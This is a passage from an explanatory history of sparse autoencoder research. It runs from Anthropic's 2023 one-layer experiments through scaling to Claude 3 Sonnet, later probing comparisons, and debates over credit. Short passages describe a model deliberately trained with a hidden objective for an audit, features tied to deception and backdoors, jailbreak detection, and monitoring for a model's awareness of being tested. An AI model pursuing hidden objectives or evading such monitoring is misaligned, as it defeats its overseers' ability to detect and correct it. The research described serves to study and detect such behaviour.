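
Arabic script made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. The share rose from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent where it was strongest. The feature was inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The correlation between the feature's strength and the program's score was 0.74 across 40 million tokens.

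The correlation was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The low score for base64 is due more to the program than to the feature, because the program also responded to hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary had a separate feature. When the DNA program and the DNA feature disagreed, the text was usually DNA containing a space or an unusual character.

The researchers tested whether the model used the Arabic feature by removing the feature's contribution to the activation, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also had the model continue the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" while they held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model produced Arabic text instead of numbers.

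No single neuron matched the Arabic feature. The feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Human ratings

To find out whether typical features were also interpretable, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each one out of 14, based on how confident he was in his explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely.

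Jermyn saw text from 11 equal intervals spanning the whole range of activations and rated each interval separately. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only the text that activates them most, as researchers often did in earlier studies.

The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not even guess what the typical neuron represented. The difference is far too large to come from small errors of judgement. Still, all the ratings came from one person who was working on the project, and he may sometimes have recognised a feature by how rarely it was active.

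### Automated ratings

The researchers had Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, explain each feature from up to 49 examples and then predict its activation on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. They based the method on OpenAI's, which the Cunningham group also used, but the passages again covered the whole range of activations. Features scored clearly higher than neurons.

In a second test, Claude used only the explanation to predict whether the feature would make a given next token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A feature can do well on this test only if its explanation also fits its effect on the output.

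The first test heavily overrepresented text on which the features were active. When the researchers reweighted the passages to match a random sample, many features scored close to zero. This correction is severe for rare features. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and its explanation gives a false alarm on one token in 1,000, there are ten false alarms for every true case, even though the explanation is right about 99.9 percent of tokens. The low scores show that short explanations rarely identify exactly when a feature will be active, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

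### A control with shuffled weights

To see how much of this readability could come from the text alone, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. On the automated test of activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the original model's.

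Many of the scrambled model's features responded only to a single token, such as "nature" or "file", which made them easy to explain and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher, and the scrambled model's scored about as low as polysemantic neurons. Jermyn's ratings also favored the real model, and Claude's judgements about the scrambled model's next tokens were no better than chance.

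This control also affects how to read the Cunningham paper, whose main evidence for readability was an automated score of the same kind. Its learned features scored higher than other directions taken from the same trained models, and that comparison still holds. But the scores alone don't show how much of the readability came from the model's learning and how much from the text. This is especially true in the early layers, where the advantage was largest and simple single-token features are likely to be common. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues that also found similar average scores for trained and randomised models in several settings.

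### How much of the layer the features explain

To measure how much the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the MLP activations with their reconstructions and compared the damage with that of setting the whole layer to zero:

share recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the language model's normal loss, L_rec is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and L_zero is its loss with the layer set to zero. The main dictionary recovered 79 percent. The largest one, trained with a weak sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5 percent.

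These figures are probably too generous, as the researchers warned, because a model does unusually badly when its MLP layer suddenly outputs nothing. They found that a transformer trained from the start with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages. The remaining loss may be hard to recover, since it could depend on a very large number of rare features. The calculation also counts every feature in the dictionary, including those that nobody can explain.

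### Feature splitting

The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one responded to letters and another to digits. The distinction helps the model because its tokenizer merges neighbouring digits in a base64 string into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third feature, which nobody had thought to look for, puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

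Features in a smaller dictionary could both divide and merge to form the features of a larger one, so splitting did not produce a neat tree. The finer features also had more specific effects. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, while a finer one for "the" in writing on machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features for "the" in different contexts.

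The L1 penalty could produce these features. Suppose the model has one direction for "the" and another, at right angles to it, for physics. When both are active with strength 1, their sum has a length of 1.41. Describing the sum with the model's two directions gives a penalty of 2, but using a single dictionary direction for "the in physics" gives a penalty of only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore combine features that the model keeps separate.

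The researchers thought the model probably had some of these combined features. If it had only the two separate ones, their effects on the next token would add up, giving some support to every word that often follows "the" and to every word common in physics. A combined feature can favor exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics. Both explanations could be true of different features, and splitting alone does not show which one applies to a given feature.

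Splitting also changed the question of how many features a dictionary should have. The interim report had looked for signs of one correct size, and the toy models had features spread out as evenly as possible. Bricken and colleagues now suspected that real features form tight clusters with similar meanings and effects. A small dictionary would then summarize them roughly, with one direction per cluster, and a larger one would add detail, so the exact size would matter less.

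This would explain why the paper's smallest dictionaries had features that responded to every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Representing the current token by itself is of little use in an MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features for "P" in particular contexts. Riggs had found similar single-word features in the residual stream, where they are less surprising because that stream carries the current token's identity.

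Some features also worked together across tokens. One responded to words in capitals and made an underscore more likely, and another responded to underscores and made words in capitals more likely, which helped the model produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In a larger dictionary, a chain of features reproduced part of a standard phrase from software licences, which suggests the model had memorised it.

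### Agreement between two models

If features are properties of the models rather than accidents of training, two models trained in the same way should share many of them. The researchers trained a second transformer with different random starting weights, learned a dictionary for it, and matched each feature in the first model to the feature in the second with the most correlated activations. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

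The Arabic feature's match had a correlation of 0.91. Some pairs activated on similar text but seemed to affect the output differently. Two features for the abbreviation of the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations had almost identical activations, with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both made the full stop that comes next much more likely. They differed only in small effects on thousands of other tokens, which were already so unlikely that the differences hardly mattered.

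This test is stronger than the earlier ones by Conjecture and the Cunningham group, which compared two dictionaries for one model. But both transformers had the same design and training text, so features that come from the text would recur in both. The comparison with neurons was also slightly uneven, because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

### Side by side with the Cunningham paper

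Robert Huben, who had worked on the Cunningham paper, compared the two projects in October 2023. The table combines his comparison with details from the papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations read | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | Their own models, with one layer |
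| Parameters, not counting the vocabulary | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Data for each autoencoder | About 10 million activations, sometimes up to 50 million | 8 billion activations |
| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied (shared) | Untied (separate) |
| Offsets (biases) | In the encoder only | In the encoder, plus one that centres the data |
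| Dead features | Left alone | Restarted during training |
| Compared with | Single coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA | Neurons and a model with shuffled weights |
| Scored by | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 and a human rater |
| Tests found in only one paper | Patching features in a naming task; tracing features through layers | Holding a feature at a high value; matching features between models; predicting next tokens from explanations |

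Cunningham and colleagues provided better evidence than Anthropic did that the method works on ordinary language models. They studied Pythia models, which they had not designed for the purpose, and the larger one had about 1,500 times as many non-embedding parameters as Anthropic's model. They also compared their features with directions chosen by other methods. Anthropic compared its features with neurons, which leaves open whether a simpler method, such as ICA, would have found many of the same features.

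Anthropic's team provided much better evidence about individual features. They rated weak activations as well as strong ones, tested how each feature affected the output as well as what activated it, and checked what the method would find in an untrained model. Their dictionary for an MLP layer was also truly overcomplete, whereas many of the Cunningham group's MLP features had died.

The papers' reconstruction measures aren't comparable, so they can't show which dictionaries were better. In the Cunningham paper, reconstruction error raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a loss increase of 0.47. The residual stream carries all the model's information at that point, so any error in reconstructing it affects the whole prediction. In Anthropic's model, information can bypass the MLP layer, and the 79 percent measures only how much of that layer's contribution was recovered.

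### Resources and ideas

The amount of training data is the largest difference in the table, and it determines which features an autoencoder can learn. A feature active on one token in a million appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion activations, but only ten times in 10 million.

Training on more data would have required only modest computing resources. The Cunningham group's runs took less than an hour each on one graphics card. In Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), a single researcher trained an autoencoder on 2 billion activations in about 12 hours, also on one card. At that rate, 8 billion would take two days. A small group could probably have used far more data if it had known how much difference this would make, although storing and shuffling that many activations takes some engineering.

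Anthropic had a clearer advantage in labour. Its paper has 24 authors, compared with five for the Cunningham paper. The Anthropic team trained its own language models, rated features by hand, and built a website where readers could browse the features of 90 dictionaries.

A small group could also have used the restarts, the centring offset and the shuffled-weight control, and the Cunningham group was already planning restarts. Anthropic, in turn, could easily have run the comparisons with PCA and ICA. A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought that much of the influence of Bricken and colleagues' paper came from its early evidence that the method worked, concepts like feature splitting, and its practical advice on training.

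The two groups disagreed most directly about whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. According to Ewart, Cunningham thought that shared weights were closer to how an MLP layer reads a feature, with a single dot product. Ewart doubted this, because separate weights let the encoder correct for interference, and that correction is also a simple linear step. Huben liked that shared weights made it easy to remove a feature. If a feature has strength 5, subtracting 5 times its direction brings the encoder's reading to exactly zero.

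Subtraction can also remove a feature when the encoder and dictionary weights are separate. If a feature reads 5, subtracting 5 times its dictionary direction d lowers the reading by 5 times the dot product of d and the feature's encoder weights, so the reading falls to zero if that dot product is 1. A commenter on Nanda's post noted that in Anthropic's plots the dot product was close to 1 for all but the rarest features. Huben's concern is therefore mostly theoretical, and separate weights reduce interference in practice.

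Scaling up depended much more on resources. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might even take more compute than training the language model. Conjecture's researchers had made a similar estimate and begun to doubt the approach. Anthropic's announcement of the results, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, said that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". That confidence was based on a one-layer model, and the paper itself listed open scientific problems, including how to recognise a good feature.

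### Nanda's replication

Anthropic had discussed preliminary results with several outside researchers and invited them to comment. Nanda responded with an independent replication on an existing one-layer transformer with 2,048 neurons. The model used the GELU activation function, a smoother relative of ReLU, and was trained on text that was 80 percent web pages and 20 percent Python code. His autoencoder had 16,384 features.

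The main results held up. The reconstructions recovered 92 percent of the layer's contribution to the loss, and six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable. One responded to phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" more likely. He also showed that the loss measure is generous, since replacing every neuron's activation with its average recovered 25 percent even though it removes all information about the text.

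His features were spread over many neurons. For 92 percent of them, the ten most important neurons accounted for only a small part of the direction. The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder weights and its dictionary direction was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. If shared weights had been the natural solution, training would have brought the two much closer. Another commenter calculated that the dictionary directions of the ordinary features overlapped more than random directions would, which fits Anthropic's idea that features form clusters.

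Nanda also pointed out an inefficiency in training autoencoders on MLP activations. The 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions of the activations cannot affect the output, but an autoencoder still uses part of its capacity on them. Anthropic's model has the same ratio, with 512 neurons and 128 dimensions. Nanda suggested training the autoencoder on the MLP layer's output instead, which would make it four times smaller.

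The most surprising result was that about 60 percent of the dictionary's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These features seemed meaningless, and removing them all lowered the recovered share only from 92 to 91 percent. The other 40 percent still amounted to about three features per neuron. In Anthropic's main dictionary, 11 percent of features were dead or extremely rare.

The rare features' encoder weights pointed in almost the same direction. For 97.5 percent of these features, the cosine similarity to the group's average was above 0.95, and on one input 95 percent of them were active together. Their dictionary directions, however, varied widely. A second autoencoder with different random starting weights learned nearly the same encoder direction, so the direction seemed to reflect something about the language model. When Nanda trained an autoencoder that could not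 use this direction, a new group of rare features formed around a different one.

A commenter suggested that these features were dying. A useless hidden unit adds less to the loss the less often it is active, so training moves its encoder weights towards a direction in which the activations almost never point. The encoder weights of all useless units would then point in nearly the same direction. Since a unit's weights change only when it is active, they change more slowly as it activates less often, and many units would still be rare rather than dead when training stopped. Anthropic found that longer training killed more of its rarest features, which supports this explanation.

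Nanda found the explanation persuasive, but dying features should become steadily rarer, and his began to activate more often after about 1.6 billion tokens. His training code may be part of the reason. He restarted rare features with new random weights instead of using Anthropic's more careful procedure. He also later found that his code removed the gradient that changes a direction's length but did not reset the length to one. When he repeated the experiment using the MLP layers' output in a two-layer model, he got some dead features and only a few very rare ones.

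## 2024 to 2026: scaling to large models and what the method proved worth

After *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic wanted to test whether engineering was the main remaining obstacle. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They used the finished chat model and did not publish its size.

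### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The team read activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also suspected that large models often build a single feature across several layers. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so an autoencoder there can find the parts of such a feature together, but it misses any part that later layers add.

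They trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead after training | Living features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 percent | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35 percent | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65 percent | about 12 million |

The researchers counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on any token in a sample of 10 million. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many living features. In each dictionary, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

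Training at this scale takes a lot of compute, so the team used scaling laws to choose the settings. These are formulas, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predict how the loss falls as compute increases. The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary therefore has to be trained on less data.

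Templeton and colleagues varied the number of features and the number of training steps, looking for the best combination at each compute budget. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power of the budget, so each doubling of compute lowered it by about the same percentage. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary and the range of learning rates to try.

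This approach treats the training loss as a measure of quality. In 2023, Anthropic's team had found no single number that measured a dictionary's quality. They now found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features when the sparsity penalty was reasonable, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure. The scaling laws predict how to lower the loss, and only indirectly how to get better features.

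### Old and new parts of the method

A member of one of the 2023 teams wrote in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* that the architecture was almost identical to what that team and Anthropic had used eight months earlier, apart from the size of the dictionaries. The details mostly support this:

| Part of the 2024 method | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer with ReLU and an L1 penalty | Conjecture in 2022; the Cunningham group and Anthropic in 2023 |
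| Training on the residual stream | Yun and colleagues in 2021, with a different solver; the Cunningham group in 2023 |
| Separate encoder and decoder weights | Anthropic in 2023 |
| Scoring features with a language model | OpenAI, the Cunningham group and Anthropic in 2023 |
| Steering the model by fixing a feature's strength | Anthropic in 2023 |
| Dictionary directions of any length | New in 2024 |
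| Scaling laws for dictionary size and training time | Familiar from language models, but in neither 2023 paper |
| Millions of features | At most 131,072 in 2023 |

The change to the directions' length simplified training. The earlier autoencoders had to keep every direction at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength by its direction's length inside the penalty:

penalty = λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

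The autoencoder can no longer lower the penalty by halving a strength and doubling the length of its direction. Trenton Bricken proposed this change, and the team considered it one of their bigger improvements.

Much of the remaining work was engineering. The team split each autoencoder across several chips, built a way to shuffle far larger sets of activations, and adapted its displays to millions of features. Hoagy Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, did the preliminary work on using Sonnet's residual stream instead of its MLP neurons. His work is the most direct link between the Cunningham paper and the scaled method, although any team could have chosen the residual stream on its own because it requires less compute.

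### Steering and tracing features

One feature in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Russian, Korean and Greek. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

A feature in the smallest dictionary responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose.

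To test what such features do, Templeton and colleagues changed one feature's strength from f to a chosen value g at every token:

x′ = x + (g − f)d

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stayed in the model's activations, so its errors did not disturb the model. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value made Claude begin to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the code error feature to a high value made the model report an error in correct code, while a strongly negative value made it predict what faulty code would have produced without the bug.

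These interventions usually worked only at strengths higher than any found in ordinary text. They show that a direction can influence the output in a way that matches its label, but they are weaker evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

One experiment removed features instead of amplifying them, which gives better evidence of how the model normally uses them. The researchers had the model complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed the active features one at a time. The five features that contributed most to the answer "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

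When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked because other prompts often revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

Anthropic also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text that activated a feature matched the feature's label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, strong activations scored high and weak ones much lower. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimated from the published plot that strong activations made up less than a tenth of the total. The typical activation was on text that Opus rated irrelevant to the bridge.

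Templeton and colleagues argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting weak ones to zero makes features more specific with little loss in reconstruction quality. This is a reasonable defence of using features for steering. It is a weaker defence of using the code error feature to detect errors, because a high threshold would miss some errors and a low one would cause many false alarms.

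### Features the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that were rarer in text were less likely to have their own features. A concept had about a 50 percent chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of living features.

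By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living features. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute then grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million living features to a billion would take about 83 times as many features and 7,000 times as much compute.

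Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the language model, as Conjecture had feared in 2022. A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone looking for a particular concept, such as a plan to deceive the user, cannot rely on the dictionary to have a feature for it.

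*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked in the largest dictionary for counterparts to 22 safety-related features from the smallest, and found related features for only seven. The comparison relied on short labels, so it may have missed some matches. Still, a larger dictionary does not simply add new features to those in a smaller one.

The largest dictionary had features related to deception, flattery, biological weapons and back doors in software. Templeton and colleagues warned that such features are unsurprising in a model trained on text about these subjects, and that their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

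### Scaling at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other large companies were also trying to scale sparse autoencoders. A month before Anthropic's paper, one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team was already to scale them to larger models (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). By August, the company had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

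Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* in June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper. They had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Work on this scale takes longer than two weeks, so OpenAI must have started well before Anthropic published.

Both companies also improved on the L1 penalty. OpenAI's TopK autoencoder keeps the K strongest hidden units for each token and sets the rest to zero. If four units have strengths of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, and K is 2, the output is 5, 3, 0 and 0. An L1 penalty would have shrunk the two strong units too. DeepMind's Gated autoencoder also reduces this shrinkage, by computing whether a unit is active separately from how strong it is.

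Anthropic tested both designs and confirmed that they reconstructed activations considerably better than its standard autoencoder at the same sparsity. In a blind rating of 100 features, the researchers found no clear difference in interpretability between the designs. But the new designs had more features that were active very often. One TopK dictionary with K at 50 had 8,076 features active on more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 in a standard dictionary with 38 active features per token. With K at 100, dozens of features were active on more than one token in ten, and these seemed largely uninterpretable.

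### Casper's criticism

In early May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher who had urged the field to test interpretability on practical tasks, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next autoencoder paper. He judged that the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fulfilled three of them. For instance, it showed that researchers could find safety-related features, but it did not show that they could remove a harmful behaviour as effectively as existing methods.

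Casper praised the experiments but wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations. He gave it 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and −p for each one it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74. Three predictions were fulfilled, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which means the paper fulfilled 0.74 fewer predictions than he expected.

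He objected mainly that Anthropic had shown striking examples instead of setting a task in advance and comparing autoencoders with other methods. He thought the company oversold these results and avoided the peer review that might have corrected this. He began to wonder whether the research did more to make Anthropic look safe than to make its models safer. He also mentioned a policy memo that treated the opacity of AI models as a solved problem.

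One commenter replied that a16z, the venture capital firm behind the memo, was responsible for that claim, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained unsolved. Casper accepted most of this but still thought broad statements about interpretable features in large models had contributed to the misunderstanding.

Another asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen what to steer after seeing which features they had, and had not compared the results with other methods. The paper does include a small comparison, for which Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtracting the activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones. Most of these directions steered the model poorly, but this is a weak baseline, and they acknowledged that they had not tested their features rigorously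 against other steering methods.

In a third reply, a commenter wrote that Anthropic was right to do the scaling experiment first, because independent researchers could not run it but could test the robustness of autoencoders on small models. The commenter would side with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on such tests within a year.

### Tests against simpler methods

The comparisons Casper had asked for came within the year, mostly from other groups. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

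The standard tool for this is a linear probe trained on the whole activation. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to generalise better, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training prompts.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features together fitted them and worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

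The autoencoder also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on the new kinds.

The linear probe was almost perfect, so the autoencoder could at best have tied with it. The test is good evidence that the autoencoder's features did not generalise better on this task, but it could not show whether they would do better on tasks where linear probes fail. Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even an ideal autoencoder should outperform the probe, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and an accidental pattern in the data can also have its own feature.

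They decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They based this on several projects, including work by other groups that had found similarly weak results for steering and for making models forget information. They still expected autoencoders to help explore puzzling behaviour.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on a much wider range of datasets. They focused on difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, where readable features might help. They also used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Autoencoder probes sometimes beat the baselines on individual datasets, but not consistently. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative"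 than those they had posted a few months earlier.

One disputed advantage of autoencoder features was in detecting information spread over a long prompt. If a feature has strengths of 0, 6, 0 and 0 on four tokens, a probe that uses only the last token misses it, while one that takes the maximum over all tokens gets 6. A team including Trenton Bricken found that taking the maximum gave autoencoder features a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a similar advantage, but it shrank when they compared the features with a linear probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

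Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this does not explain every disagreement about probing. For example, a study by Gallifant and colleagues reported good results for autoencoder features, but it used different features and classifiers, and its baseline used only the last token. Features can also classify well without improving on strong baselines.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Comparisons with untrained networks affected the case for readability. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

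For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

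A random network can produce readable features because it passes on structure that is already in the text. If the input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The strengths and their sparsity stay the same even though the directions change. A feature for one word in the input can therefore remain a feature for that word deeper in the network, even if the network computes nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues treated this as a possible explanation and did not establish how much of the effect it accounts for.

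They did find that features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those from random models stayed simple. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models such as Pythia-70M, on which the Cunningham group did most of its scoring. The result therefore casts less doubt on the 2023 comparisons than on the use of average scores as evidence that features of large models reflect learned computation.

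Smith and colleagues found another problem with averages, which count rare and common features equally. A dictionary could have 9,900 clear features, each active on one token in 10,000, and 100 unclear ones, each active on half of all tokens. Then 99 percent of the features would be clear, but a typical token would activate about one clear feature and 50 unclear ones. The researchers recommended also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

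### Use in audits and monitoring

Sparse autoencoders have given their best results in searches where nobody knows beforehand what to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have told the datasets apart without detecting harm. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their probes, so the autoencoder had helped the linear probe that later outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, could find such problems with simpler methods, such as reading the texts on which a linear probe gives its highest values.

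An experiment at Anthropic had a similar outcome. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. A member of the project later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, which made the autoencoders' contribution less impressive.

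*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Templeton and colleagues kept the May 2024 date and the original three dictionaries, so it is not a new study. The main addition is an abstract, which acknowledges that the set of features is incomplete and that the researchers lack rigorous ways to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

By then Anthropic was using autoencoders in its safety work. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as a valuable tool for investigating conversations in which a model had behaved worryingly. Researchers look for features active in the conversation, such as those for distress or the model's awareness that someone is testing it. They can then monitor other conversations for the same features, or trace how the features contribute to the output. This is the company's account of its own practice, and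 it doesn't compare autoencoders with linear probes.

It also describes the practical difficulty of reading an autoencoder's output, which has a separate set of active features for every token. Many of these features concern grammar or particular words. With 100 active features per token, a 500-token reply gives 50,000 feature activations.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages, so that the same reply would have about 100 active features in total. They tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

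Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the new features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time using the new features, compared with 95 percent using the ordinary features, which often identify specific words in the text.

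## Who should get credit

The researchers who worked out the mathematics of sparse dictionaries were not the ones who applied it to transformers. Still others explained why networks might need it, ran the first public test of sparse autoencoders against superposition, gathered the best evidence and scaled the method up. Each contribution has its own strongest claimant:

| Contribution | Best claim | Limit or rival claim |
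|---|---|---|
| Learning a dictionary by favoring sparse descriptions | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | They worked on images |
| A sparse autoencoder for language | Subramanian and colleagues, 2018 | They used fixed word vectors |
| Dictionary learning on a transformer | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Their dictionary was probably too small to separate overlapping features |
| Superposition as a reason to look for more features than dimensions | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Arora and colleagues had described word senses in "linear superposition" |
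| First public test of sparse autoencoders against superposition | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022 | The test succeeded only on artificial data |
| Most convincing evidence from a language model | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues published first and used more ordinary models |
| Scaling to a production model | Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI published similar work two weeks later |

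Sharkey, Braun and Millidge added evidence that the simplest form of sparse autoencoder can undo superposition, though they did not invent the sparse autoencoder itself. In *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they said they were publishing mainly to let people know that "no fancy sparse coding methods are needed", at least for artificial data.

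Even if a result on artificial data doesn't count as a demonstration, the independent researchers were still first. In April 2023, Sharkey and colleagues released slides listing readable features from a small language model. In July, Cunningham published a comparison of such features with neurons and other baselines. Anthropic's paper came out in October.

Anthropic's researchers may have had the idea just as early. One of them commented on the interim report that the team was already working on very similar things. According to the contributions statement in the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Trenton Bricken initially implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for them, but the statement gives no date. Scientists normally settle priority by publication, partly because outsiders cannot check when someone had an idea. By that rule, Sharkey and colleagues get credit for the first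 public test.

Credit for superposition is less clear. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern idea to early work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. Elhage and colleagues have a stronger claim to having motivated dictionary learning on language models, because they showed when a network gains by overlapping its features and proposed searching for an overcomplete set of directions after training. Researchers at Conjecture cited Anthropic's results as their reason for starting their own work.

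### What the researchers wrote about one another

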